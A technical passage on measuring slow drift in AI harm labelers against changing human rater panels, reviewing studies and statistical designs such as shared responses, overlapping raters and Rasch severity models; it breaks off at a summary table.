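Some tests don't need the raters' identities because they have a different purpose. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI labeler can replace one human rater on a panel. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, swaps one for the AI label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the labeler fails if it could raise disagreement by more than 10%, for example by lowering alpha from 0.60 to below 0.56. About 100 items are often enough.

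This test is useful before a developer replaces people with a model, but it is poor at detecting drift. A labeler and its more lenient successor can both pass, since alpha doesn't show whether the labels have become more or less strict. Omar and colleagues also recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The DICES ratings barely meet that threshold, and the D3CODE ratings fall below it.

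### Slow drift is smaller than the simulated changes

In the study that tracked raters, ε ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. Drift would be much harder to detect in a labeler that changes only 1% to 3% of its labels per generation. When ε fell from 0.3 to 0.2 in the tracked DICES results, the budget for mean absolute error rose from 1,000 to 2,500 ratings. This is consistent with the usual rule that halving an effect quadruples the data needed to detect it. Under that rule, the budget would be 2,250 ratings, and 2,500 was the next budget the researchers tested. By the same rule, an ε of 0.03 would require about 100,000 ratings, and much of the increase would have to come from adding raters rather than items.

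Even that is probably too optimistic for mean absolute error. A small downward shift in the model's share of "unsafe" ratings reduces the error on items where that share was slightly above the panel's, but increases it on items where the share was already below. When the shift is smaller than the random variation between panels, these changes largely cancel.

Google's *Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET)*, the code behind these simulators, lets the user set any level of disturbance, and the example in its instructions uses 0.02.

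Ratings by two real groups of people are a better guide to small differences. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. The raters chose the better response rather than the less harmful one. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with an SD of 1.9. On items where their verdicts were consistent, three AI judges also agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. If a developer checked a judge against experts first and crowdworkers later, this apparent rise in agreement could hide several generations of slow drift.

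### Random noise is not drift

The simulation also flips labels at random, which is a poor model of a labeler becoming more lenient or more strict. Suppose a labeler marks 300 of 1,000 texts as harmful. If 30 labels flip at random, about nine change from harmful to harmless and 21 change the other way, so the total rises to 312 and the labeler looks slightly stricter. If the labeler instead becomes more lenient and all 30 flips go from harmful to harmless, the total falls to 270.

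Wein and colleagues' simulator moves model B's average rating for each item by a random amount between −ε and +ε, so the shifts almost completely cancel across items. With ε = 0.1, individual items move by 5 points on average, but the mean of 1,000 items typically moves by only about 0.2 points. A check for a change in overall strictness would find almost nothing.

Random noise is easier to detect than drift when the developer measures agreement with people, because it also changes labels that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose raters split 95 to 5 on 80% of the items and 60 to 40 on the other, contested items. If the labeler starts with the majority label, a random flip lowers its agreement with a typical rater on that item by 76 points on average, while a flip on a contested item lowers it by only 20. If all the drift happens on contested items, agreement falls about a quarter as much per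 flip, and detecting the drift takes roughly 14 times as many ratings.

### What a simulation of slow drift would need

A simulation of drift could start from the same DICES ratings but replace models A and B with simulated labelers that give one label per item, as an AI labeler does. The first labeler could mark a conversation as unsafe when at least half of the 123 raters do. Each later generation would require a slightly larger share of raters, chosen so that about 1% of the labels flip each time. The flips would fall on contested conversations, as they probably do in practice, and the drift would accumulate. Separate runs could simulate a labeler that changes how it ranks items by harmfulness, or one that gradually separates harmful from harmless texts less sharply.

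Each run of the existing experiments compares both models with the same reference panel G. A drift simulation should also draw a new panel for each generation, keeping each person's ratings together. To measure how often chance produces false alarms, the simulation should include a comparison in which the labeler stays the same while the panels change. The researcher could report how many generations typically pass before the check detects the drift.

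Such a simulation would still draw every panel from the same 123 people, and separately recruited panels can differ more than panels drawn from one pool. *Forest vs Tree* states that it did not explore other noise models or validate its results on newly collected ratings. That validation would have required several large sets of annotations and more money than the lab had.

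## What repeated measurements with changing raters show

Several projects have collected human judgments in separate rounds, some with new raters and some with the same ones. Their results show how much of an apparent change in judgments can come from the raters.

### Two generations of chatbots, two panels

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, by researchers at the data company Appen, compared four chatbots with their successors. The study measured drift in the chatbots' responses rather than in an AI labeler's labels, but here too the raters changed between the two measurements.

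The study used 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, written by professional red teamers, who try to provoke unsafe answers. Half of the prompts were text only and half combined text with an image. In the first phase, the researchers gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and 17 annotators rated the responses from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). In the second, they gave the same prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, and 12 annotators rated the new responses. The average response received about 16 ratings in the first phase and 12 in the second, so almost every annotator in each phase rated almost every response. The two phases produced 82,256 ratings in total.

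The researchers report that the GPT and Claude families became more vulnerable and the Pixtral and Qwen families less so. The table gives the change in each family, calculated from the published counts and model estimates:

| Family | Ratings above "not at all harmful" | Ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse | Change in the statistical model (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | +0.36 |
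| Claude | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | +0.72 |
| Pixtral | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | −0.61 |
| Qwen | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | −0.34 |

The last column averages the two kinds of prompt. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an increase of 0.7 doubles the odds of a more harmful rating.

Whether GPT's responses were rated harmful more or less often over time depends on which ratings count as harmful. "Mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% to 14%, while ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse became slightly less common. Annotators disagreed most often about whether a response deserved a 1 or a 2, so a new panel with a slightly stricter standard could produce much of the rise in "mildly harmful" ratings. But the chatbot's style also changed. Annotators marked 63% of their ratings of GPT-4o as standard refusals, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Some raters may consider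 a careful answer to a bad question mildly harmful, even though they would find little to object to in a flat refusal.

### How much uncertainty the new panel added

The researchers fitted a model in which each prompt, chatbot and annotator has its own effect on the ratings. The published coefficients compare the other seven chatbots with GPT-4o on prompts with images. Their standard errors are 0.06 or 0.07 for the three chatbots from the first phase and 0.23 or 0.24 for the four from the second.

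The second phase had somewhat fewer ratings, 8,712 per chatbot instead of 11,852, but that can't quadruple the error. The change of annotators can. The paper gives the variance between annotators as 0.36, an SD of 0.6 log-odds. For fresh panels of 17 and 12 people, the severity part of the standard error is

√(0.36/17 + 0.36/12) ≈ 0.23

Adding the variance from a standard error of 0.06 barely changes the result, so the change of annotators accounts for nearly all of the increase. This is a reconstruction, because the paper doesn't break its standard errors into parts.

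The smallest shift that a comparison would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times its standard error, as for the noise floor. That is about 0.17 log-odds when the same panel rates both chatbots and 0.67 when different panels do. If a rater has a 20% chance of finding a response harmful, a shift of 0.17 raises that chance to 23%, and a shift of 0.67 raises it to 33%. With different panels, even unlimited prompts would reduce the smallest detectable shift only to 0.63. Reducing the severity part of the error to 0.06 would take about 200 annotators in each panel.

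Only Claude's change of +0.72 exceeds 0.67. Pixtral's change of −0.61 would still be statistically significant, since the threshold is about 0.47, but the average changes for GPT and Qwen would not be. Two random panels of these sizes would differ by at least 0.36 about one time in nine, even if the chatbots had not changed.

GPT's average change was small because its harm estimate rose by about 1.4 on prompts with images but fell by about 0.7 on text-only prompts. A panel that was stricter overall would have raised both estimates.

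The researchers warn that the fitting procedure did not fully converge, so the coefficients and the variance may be inaccurate. The standard error of 0.06 is also probably too low, because the model allows for differences between prompts and between annotators but treats the 16 or so ratings of a single response as separate evidence about the chatbot.

The attack success rates, which measure how often a prompt produced a harmful response, also differ within the paper. For GPT-4o, the main text gives 0.067 with images and 0.043 without, while the appendix gives 0.09 and 0.30. The published rating counts fit the appendix figures. GPT-5's text-only rate was 0.26, which is a large increase from GPT-4o's rate in the main text but a small decrease from its rate in the appendix.

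Another table compares the eight chatbots in pairs and gives a difference of 7.91 between GPT-4o and GPT-5. This figure matches the refusal estimates, not the harm estimates, which differ by less than 0.4 between the two chatbots when averaged over the two kinds of prompt.

### What a rater effect can correct

The paper does not state how many annotators served in both phases. Its analysis of refusals includes 29 participants, the sum of the 17 in the first phase and the 12 in the second, which implies that nobody served in both. If all 12 second-phase annotators had come from the first panel, the part of the error due to severity would have been at most about 0.09, because much of their individual strictness would have cancelled out.

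Within a phase, the rater effect works well. Annotators did not rate responses to their own prompts, so different people skipped different items, and the model can allow for a strict person having skipped some of them. Between phases, it can't do the same. In simplified form, the model is

log-odds of a rating above a given level = prompt + chatbot + severity − threshold

If every second-phase annotator were 0.3 stricter than the model estimates and every second-phase chatbot were 0.3 less harmful, the sum of strictness and harmfulness would stay the same for every rating, because second-phase annotators rated only second-phase chatbots. The data therefore fit both sets of values equally well.

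The model assumes that all 29 rater severities come from one normal distribution centred on zero. This widens the standard errors to reflect chance differences in who was recruited, but it doesn't remove the second panel's actual strictness from the estimates. Without the rater effect, the standard errors would have been far smaller, and all four changes would probably have looked highly significant. The standard errors are still too small if Appen recruited the second panel from a stricter population.

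Comparisons between families are more reliable. A stricter panel raises the ratings of all four new chatbots together, so its strictness cancels when one family's change is subtracted from another's. Claude's ratings rose by 1.3 log-odds relative to Pixtral's. The new panel could have caused this only if it was especially strict with the kind of responses Claude gives.

A single severity value for each rater also can't describe differences in how raters use the scale. Between the phases, the share of "not at all harmful" ratings went from 67% to 66%, while "extremely harmful" fell from 11% to 6% and "mildly harmful" rose from 6% to 11%. The newer chatbots may do milder harm, or the second panel may have been more reluctant to use the top of the scale.

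### Agreement between separate panels

A developer can at least check whether the old and new panels judge the same items alike. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose a version of Cohen's kappa for this purpose. It compares pairs of raters, one from each panel:

κₓ = 1 − (disagreement on the same item) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Wong and colleagues calculate the expected disagreement by pairing the first panel's labels with the second panel's labels across all items. A low κₓ can mean the panels have different standards, or that raters within each panel disagree with one another. To separate these two causes, they divide κₓ by the geometric mean of the two panels' internal agreement, √(κ₁κ₂). A normalised value of 1 means the panels agree with each other as much as their internal disagreement allows.

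The measure was tested on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged the same videos using the same platform and form.

| Emotion and cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
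| Contentment: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Mexico City agreed moderately well with one another about contentment, as did raters in Kuala Lumpur, but the two groups did not agree with each other at all. A developer who looked only at agreement within each panel would have missed this. Wong and colleagues add that ordinary error bars, including those from resampling, miss such differences because they are calculated as if the population of raters were fixed.

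Rating facial expressions is different from rating harm, and two panels from the same recruitment company would probably differ less than raters from two cities. However, *Harmful Language Datasets* (2023) reports that agreement between annotators remained very inconsistent when existing datasets were labeled again under alternative definitions.

The normalised coefficient is also a poor detector of severity. For yes/no labels, it is approximately

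ρ × 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two panels' underlying averages for each item, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of their labels, and d is the difference between the shares of items they label harmful. If the averages correlate perfectly but one panel labels 30% of the items harmful and the other 40%, the coefficient is still about 0.98. A developer would conclude that the panels were interchangeable, but switching between them would look like a drift of ten percentage points.

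### One new annotator

Replacing one annotator can change a small panel's results. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators decided whether news articles and Reddit posts contained stigma. Between the second and third rounds, a doctoral student replaced a psychology professor, while the other two annotators stayed.

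| Agreement (Gwet's AC1) | Round 2, 120 texts | Round 3, 150 texts |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| The two who stayed | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Third annotator with the first | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Third annotator with the second | 0.81 | 0.11 |

The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Adding the newcomer's labels raises the average from 27% to 40%. A majority vote reduces the newcomer's influence but does not remove it, because the returning annotators disagreed on 31% of the texts and the newcomer would have cast the deciding vote on all of them.

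The texts and instructions also changed in the third round, when the researchers introduced a more explicit rule for identifying stigma. But these changes affected every annotator, and agreement between the two returning annotators barely changed. Baes and colleagues reasonably attribute the fall in agreement to the new annotator.

They could do so because two annotators stayed on from the previous round. If all three had been new, the team could have seen that one disagreed with the other two, but not which side was closer to the earlier standard. The newcomer was not necessarily wrong. All the annotators specialised in stigma, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. These discussions led the team to revise the guidelines.

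### The same people, two weeks later

Keeping the same raters removes the effect of recruiting new ones, but people don't always give an item the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked US crowdworkers to label text for four tasks, including identifying offensive language. They chose 50 items per task on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and gave the crowdworkers the same items again after two weeks. Of the 30 people who began, 16 completed both rounds of every task.

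In comparisons of offensiveness, people repeated their own earlier label 74.4% of the time and matched another person's label 68.3% of the time. Because these rates are close, much of the disagreement on these items may come from people changing their answers rather than from people holding different views. The study had only 16 people and used deliberately difficult items, so the figures could be quite different for ordinary safety data. However, Abercrombie and colleagues cite an earlier study of hate speech that found a similar rate of self-agreement, 74.5%.

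The experiment was meant to use self-agreement to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. An item may be a matter of opinion if people differ from one another but repeat their own labels, and ambiguous or difficult if they also change their own labels. Two researchers then classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications did not significantly match the pattern of agreement. The two also had trouble agreeing with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 on the offensive-language items. A developer can measure how often raters change their own labels, but this experiment gives little support for using that rate to decide why raters disagree.

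When raters change their own labels, they obscure drift less than differences in severity between raters do, provided that the changes go in both directions about equally often. Suppose 20 people each relabel 1,000 items and change 26% of their labels at random. Most of the changes cancel, so the combined share of harmful labels will typically move by less than 0.4 percentage points. Comparing the two rounds could then detect a drift of about one point, whereas comparing two new panels of 20 could detect only a drift of about 13 points or more, given the severity SD of 0.15 used earlier.

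Real changes may not cancel out so completely, and two weeks is short compared with the time between generations of a labeler. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies of other language tasks in which people became less consistent as the interval between ratings grew. One of those studies covered intervals of up to a month.

Raters can also change during a single project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The group's membership did not change, but its chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests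 they were paying less attention.

Agreement was most strongly associated with the time between the students' labels. When all three labeled a tweet within a minute of one another, agreement was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The longest delays came late in the project, when the students were also busy with assignments and may have been tired of the task, so delay may not be the cause. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that they sometimes worked side by side, although they could not see one another's labels. Whatever the cause, a developer who used these same three people for every check would not have had a constant standard.

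### When harmful texts become rare

Changes in individual raters matter less if they go in different directions. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found a change that moves people in the same direction. In one experiment, participants judged whether coloured dots were blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the colour range fell gradually from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue.

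The researchers found the same effect with more complex judgments. Scientific American describes an experiment in which they showed people computer-generated faces that others had already rated from very unthreatening to very threatening. Midway through, they began showing some participants fewer threatening faces, and by the end these participants were more likely to judge fairly harmless faces as threats. Participants who evaluated mock research proposals likewise began to see innocuous ones as unethical when unethical ones became rare. Levari and colleagues report that the effect occurred even when they warned participants about it, or instructed and paid them to resist it.

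As chatbots improve, harmlessness raters could respond in the same way. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are clearly harmful and 200 are borderline. A panel calls all of the clearly harmful responses and 40% of the borderline ones harmful, 130 in total, and the AI labeler does the same. If the panel gets used to milder material and starts to call half of the borderline responses harmful, its total rises to 150. The labeler still marks 130, so it appears to have become two percentage points more lenient. Recruiting more raters doesn't help if they all see the same mix of material and all start to call more of it harmful. Fresh raters may not help either, since people's standards can shift within a single session.

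The effect can also go the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous blood cells, notes that people usually become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare. It cites earlier work in which the direction of the effect depended on whether people received feedback after each answer. Harmlessness has no answer key to provide such feedback, and results for dots and cells may not carry over to offensive jokes, so subtracting a standard correction from the panel's ratings would be risky.

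It is safer to keep the proportions of harmful, borderline and harmless texts the same at every check. Reusing the same responses ensures this, but reusing only the prompts does not, because newer chatbots may give milder responses to them. Even with the same responses, raters who spend the months between checks on milder material may return with a different idea of what counts as harmful.

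## Panel designs that reduce the effect of who is rating

With two fresh panels of 20 people, each of whom gives 100 ratings, a developer can't reliably detect a drift of less than about 14 points. Most of the noise comes from differences in how severely people rate, and some ways of reducing it are cheaper than hiring thousands of raters. The most effective use the same people, or the same responses, in both sets of ratings being compared.

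### Rating old and new responses together

A developer can save an earlier generation's responses and AI labels, and have one panel rate those responses together with the current ones. Someone who is strict with the old responses will usually be strict with the new ones too. The panel's severity therefore raises both totals, and it cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. Only the residual noise remains. If each generation's responses receive M ratings, the variance of the difference is

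2σₑ²/M

With the residual SD of 0.4 used earlier and 2,000 ratings per generation, the smallest detectable drift is 3.5 points.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested a similar design in machine translation. Professional translators had marked the errors in translations by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese. The researchers simulated many small studies by sampling from these ratings, then measured how often every significant difference between systems in one study pointed the same way in another. For German, this was about twice as likely when one translator judged every system's version of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without this rule.

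Having each translator rate equal numbers of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped a great deal, though generally less than using the same document. Equal numbers cancel a translator's overall leniency, and using the same document also cancels their strictness about a particular subject or style. A drift check can do the same by giving each rater the old and new responses to the same prompt, at different points in the session.

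The order in which annotators see examples matters because people's standards can change from one day to the next. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, had two annotators mark which examples were annoying. One marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in one batch and 10.0% in a second batch, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. If the first batch had held only old texts and the second only new ones, this change would have looked like a real difference between old and new texts. Randomizing the order means that a change in an annotator's standard affects all kinds of text about equally.

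Raters also shouldn't know which generation a response comes from or how the AI labeled it. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), for example, three annotators first scored the same five recordings separately and discussed their disagreements. They then scored 209 recordings in different random orders, without knowing which ones the researchers had tampered with and without seeing the AI judge's scores.

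Chatbot responses are harder to disguise. If the old model refused bluntly and the new one gives long, careful answers, raters can tell them apart, and some will like the new style more than others. If these preferences varied with an SD of 0.17, the largest Card and colleagues found, the smallest detectable drift with 20 raters would rise from 3.5 points to 11. Spreading the same total number of ratings over 100 raters would lower it to about 6 points.

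The main cost is that the developer pays for ratings of the old responses again at every check.

### Keeping some of the raters

Sometimes the old responses are no longer available, perhaps because they came from users whose data the developer had to delete. The developer can then bring back some of the earlier raters.

Suppose a share r of each panel's K members serves on both panels, and a person's severity in the first round has a correlation of ρ with the same person's severity in the second. The rK returning people give the two panel averages a covariance of rρσₛ²/K. The variance of a difference falls by twice the covariance, so the severity part becomes

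2σₛ²(1 − rρ)/K

If half of the raters return and their severity hasn't changed, this part of the variance halves, and the smallest detectable drift for panels of 20 falls from 13.7 points to 10.0. The gain is modest because the ten newcomers still differ from the ten people they replaced.

The developer can detect much smaller drift by looking only at how the returning raters' own totals have changed. Their severity then cancels completely, and the smallest detectable drift is 5.0 points, even though half of the ratings go unused. Including the newcomers' ratings with optimal weights lowers it only to 4.9 points.

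*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) advises never reading a raw average across a changing roster of raters. It analyses an evaluation programme in which reviewers scored an AI agent's work in fortnightly batches. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and batch and reviewer identity together explained 16.2%. One of two reviewers scored 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations lower than the other in every batch, and the gap varied more than chance would explain. The paper recommends sending part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater who works on all the batches. It also counts each new version of an AI judge as a new rater.

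When panels overlap, the developer can see which newcomers have a different standard. Baes and colleagues could trace their fall in agreement to one new annotator because the other two had stayed. But returning raters may be tired of the task or have grown used to the material. If the correlation between a person's severity in the two rounds is 0.8 instead of 1, the smallest drift detectable with ten returning raters rises from 5.0 points to 9.8, which is hardly better than comparing the raw averages.

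Hidden repeats can reveal some shifts in a rater's standard. In the study of antithesis, each of the two annotators saw 80 examples twice without being told. One gave the same label both times for 61 examples and the other for 67. The first annotator changed labels to "annoying" about as often as away from it. If most changes had gone in one direction, that would have suggested a shifting standard.

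A developer can also replace a few raters after each check. If 5 of 20 leave each time, consecutive panels share 15 people, but nobody from the first panel is left by the fifth check. Comparing the fifth check with the first then depends on a chain of comparisons between consecutive panels, each with its own error.

Another design shows raters the earlier ratings instead of keeping the same raters. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had translators revise existing error annotations and found that this improved agreement between two separate groups. Raters removed most of the false errors the researchers had planted, but a minority often accepted them. This is a risky way to gain agreement when measuring drift, because a panel that starts from the old labels will tend to miss a change in its own opinion.

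### More people, fewer responses each

Spreading the same 2,000 ratings over 100 people instead of 20 halves the noise floor, from 13.7 points to 6.9.

This works only if the ratings are divided fairly evenly. Suppose one of 20 raters does half the work and the other 19 share the rest. The panel then behaves like one with 1/Σpₗ² equally busy raters, where pₗ is each rater's share of the ratings. Here that is 3.8 raters, which raises the noise floor to about 31 points. Riley and colleagues note that many rating platforms, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, don't limit how much one person does by default. They recommend equal workloads, although their evidence is mixed. Balanced studies were more stable for German, but highly unbalanced ones were more stable for Chinese. In the Chinese data, pairs of translators agreed better about the overall ranking of the systems than about single documents.

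Giving each group of raters a separate batch raised the number of ratings needed in the experiments by Pandita and colleagues, so the developer should also avoid this.

It is feasible to give thousands of people a short rating task each. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers each rated 26 social media comments. They were paid $7 each, about $78,000 in total, and typically took 49 minutes, much of it spent answering ten questions about each comment.

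### Quotas and weights

With quotas, the developer recruits fixed numbers of people from each demographic group. With reweighting, the developer accepts whoever takes part and then counts some people's ratings more than others'. If W_g is group g's share of the target population and m_g is the average share of responses that its members call harmful, the reweighted result is

P = ΣW_g m_g

In the DICES dataset, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called a conversation about a "lynching tree" unsafe. On a panel of 4 Black and 16 White raters, the expected share calling it unsafe would be 43%. Weighting the two groups equally would count each Black rater 2.5 times and each White rater 0.625 times, raising the expected share to 53%.

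Reweighting adds noise because the result now depends heavily on four people. For differences in severity, the reweighted panel of 20 is as noisy as an evenly balanced panel of about 13. If the panel includes nobody from a group, reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

Neither method does much about differences between individuals. Demographic traits explained 8% of the variance in severity in DICES. Even if quotas removed all of that variance, the noise floor for two panels of 20 would fall only from 13.7 points to 13.2. Quotas are more valuable for large panels. The target population has to stay the same from one check to the next, because new weights can change the result as much as new raters can.

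### Estimating each rater's severity

A developer can also estimate how strict each person is and correct for it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which educational testers use to adjust for strict and lenient examiners. Let Pₖ be the probability that rater j gives response n the answer k on question i, where a higher k means more harmful. The model is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ + sⱼ − τₖ

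Here θₙ is the harmfulness of the response, δᵢ is how hard it is for a response to score highly on the question, sⱼ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the threshold between one answer and the next. Kennedy and colleagues subtract the rater term instead of adding it, so in their version a rater with a high value calls fewer comments hateful.

Because severity is measured in log-odds, it matters most for borderline responses. For example, two raters with severities of +0.5 and −0.5 might answer the same yes/no question. If the other terms add up to zero, the stricter rater says "harmful" with probability 0.62 and the more lenient one with probability 0.38. If the other terms add up to 3, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.92.

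As in the Appen comparison, the model can't link two panels that have nothing in common, because a stricter panel would explain the data as well as more harmful responses would. The developer can solve this by having both panels rate the same L responses. Any difference between their totals on those responses then comes from the panels, and the developer can subtract it from the difference on the other responses.

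The correction has noise of its own, however. In the additive model it removes a variance of 2σₛ²/K and adds 2σₑ²/(LK), so it helps only if

L > σₑ²/σₛ²

With SDs of 0.4 and 0.15, the panels need at least eight shared responses before the correction does more good than harm. If each person uses 50 of their 100 ratings on shared responses, two entirely new panels of 20 can detect a drift of about 7 points.

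Kennedy and colleagues built such links into their data collection. Every worker rated 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a shared reference set chosen to range from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They also sent each ordinary comment to four workers, in varying combinations that linked all 11,143 workers into one network. The resulting scores for 50,070 comments had a reliability of 94%, meaning about 6% of their variation was estimation error. The severity estimates were equally reliable.

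This approach requires raters to apply their own standards consistently, but not to agree with each other. The researchers removed people whose answers fitted the model poorly. This filter is fairer to a consistently strict rater than one based on agreement with the majority. But the model gives each person a single severity, so someone who finds different things hateful, rather than more or fewer things, can fit it poorly even if they are consistent.

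Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a Rasch model to OpenAI's dataset of human ratings of news summaries. Fifteen raters had scored the output of 19 sources, including human writers, on four seven-point scales. In the raw averages, T5, an older model, ranked highest among the AI systems. After the adjustment for rater effects, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. The researchers conclude that some systems had looked weak because unusually harsh raters had scored them.

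There are two reasons to doubt that explanation. Most of the raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so their severity should largely have cancelled in the raw averages. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each source, because they could not estimate a joint version that included the source, and separate fits may not share a zero point. They call their results a proof of concept. Still, the study shows that a severity model can change a conclusion, which is a reason to publish the raw figures next to the adjusted ones.

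The standard model also assumes that a rater's severity stays constant and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. It lets a rating depend on the rater's previous case, and lets a rater's ability to tell cases apart change during the session through practice or fatigue. These additions require many ratings per rater and a record of the order in which the ratings were made. A rater's severity can also depend on the question. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, the same reviewer could be stricter on graded questions and more lenient about flagging serious failures.

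Researchers can place an AI labeler on the same scale as human raters, so that drift appears as a change in its severity. The prompt has to stay fixed because changing it can also change severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, four of nine models became significantly less likely to label comments hateful.

### Letting raters mark more than one answer

Some disagreement arises because raters must choose one answer when they consider two reasonable. A rater may think a joke is harmful if a stranger tells it but harmless between friends, and the instructions may not say which to assume. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking raters to mark every answer that could reasonably apply.

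Suppose 40% of people would accept only "harmful" as a reasonable answer, 30% only "harmless" and 30% both. If raters must choose one answer and those who accept both split evenly, 55% of the panel chooses "harmful". If the next panel is more cautious when in doubt, and 80% of those who accept both choose "harmful", the figure rises to 64%, although nobody has changed their view of which answers are reasonable. If raters can instead mark every answer they find reasonable, 70% accept "harmful" and 60% accept "harmless" in both panels.

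The 55% could also come from a panel in which 55% accept only "harmful" and 45% accept only "harmless". These raters really disagree, so at least 45% of them will reject whichever label the AI gives. In the ambiguous case, a majority accepts either label. Guerdan and colleagues prove that asking raters for a single choice can't distinguish these cases unless the options cover every combination of answers a rater might accept. For a yes/no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

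The answer format can affect which AI labeler looks best. In a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight models and Mistral Small ranked seventh when researchers compared the models with single human choices. When they compared the models with sets of reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first. The original raters had given only one answer each, so the second ranking depends on an assumption about how many would also have accepted "toxic". In one analysis, assuming that 5% of the people who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" doubled the share of comments counted as toxic.

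These experiments compare AI judges, so they don't show how much more closely two successive panels would match. Strict and lenient people can also disagree about which answers are reasonable. The new format removes the noise from forced choices but leaves the other differences in how strictly people rate.

### Separate figures for agreed and contested items

An overall agreement rate does not distinguish label changes that nearly everyone would reject from changes that divide people. Suppose raters split 95 to 5 on 800 of 1,000 responses and 60 to 40 on the other 200, and the AI labeler starts with the majority label on every response. Its average agreement with a rater is 88%. Flipping 50 of the contested labels lowers agreement by one point. Flipping 11 of the widely agreed labels also lowers it by about one point, but those changes may include labeling bomb recipes harmless.

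Reporting the two groups separately shows the difference between them and can also make drift on contested items easier to detect. The 50 flips lower agreement on those items from 60% to 55%. To detect this drop, the developer needs about 1,500 independent ratings per generation if they all go to contested responses, or about 17,000 if they are spread over the whole set.

The developer has to know in advance which responses are contested, and a few ratings per response aren't enough to tell. Even when raters overall split 60/40 on a response, a panel of five will be unanimous about 9% of the time. An earlier, larger panel should therefore group the responses by how contested they are, and those groups should then stay fixed.

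Other divisions can be just as important. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared AI labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Because replies deep in a thread address other people more often, Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise with depth, while the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. Yue proves that even a kappa of 0.9 would leave the size and direction of this trend almost undetermined.

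Yue proposes sending human raters the comments that most affect the result and whose human ratings the AI labels predict worst. The estimates stay unbiased because the sampling probabilities are known, and in simulations the confidence intervals were about three quarters as wide as those from a method that sampled uniformly. This approach needs fewer ratings, but it treats the crowd's majority rating as correct, so it doesn't help when the raters change.

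Yue also had Haiku label about 60,000 comments a second time, and 2.4% of its flags changed. A slowly drifting labeler might change no more than that in a generation. A developer who measures drift by counting changed labels should therefore run the old labeler twice to learn how many change without drift.

### The designs in numbers

The table compares the designs that change who rates what. In every row, each generation's responses receive 2,000 ratings in total, with the usual severity SD of 0.15 and residual SD of 0.4. The last column assumes raters' severity changes somewhat between rounds (correlation 0.8).

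| Design | Noise floor, stable severity (points) | Noise floor, changing severity (points) |
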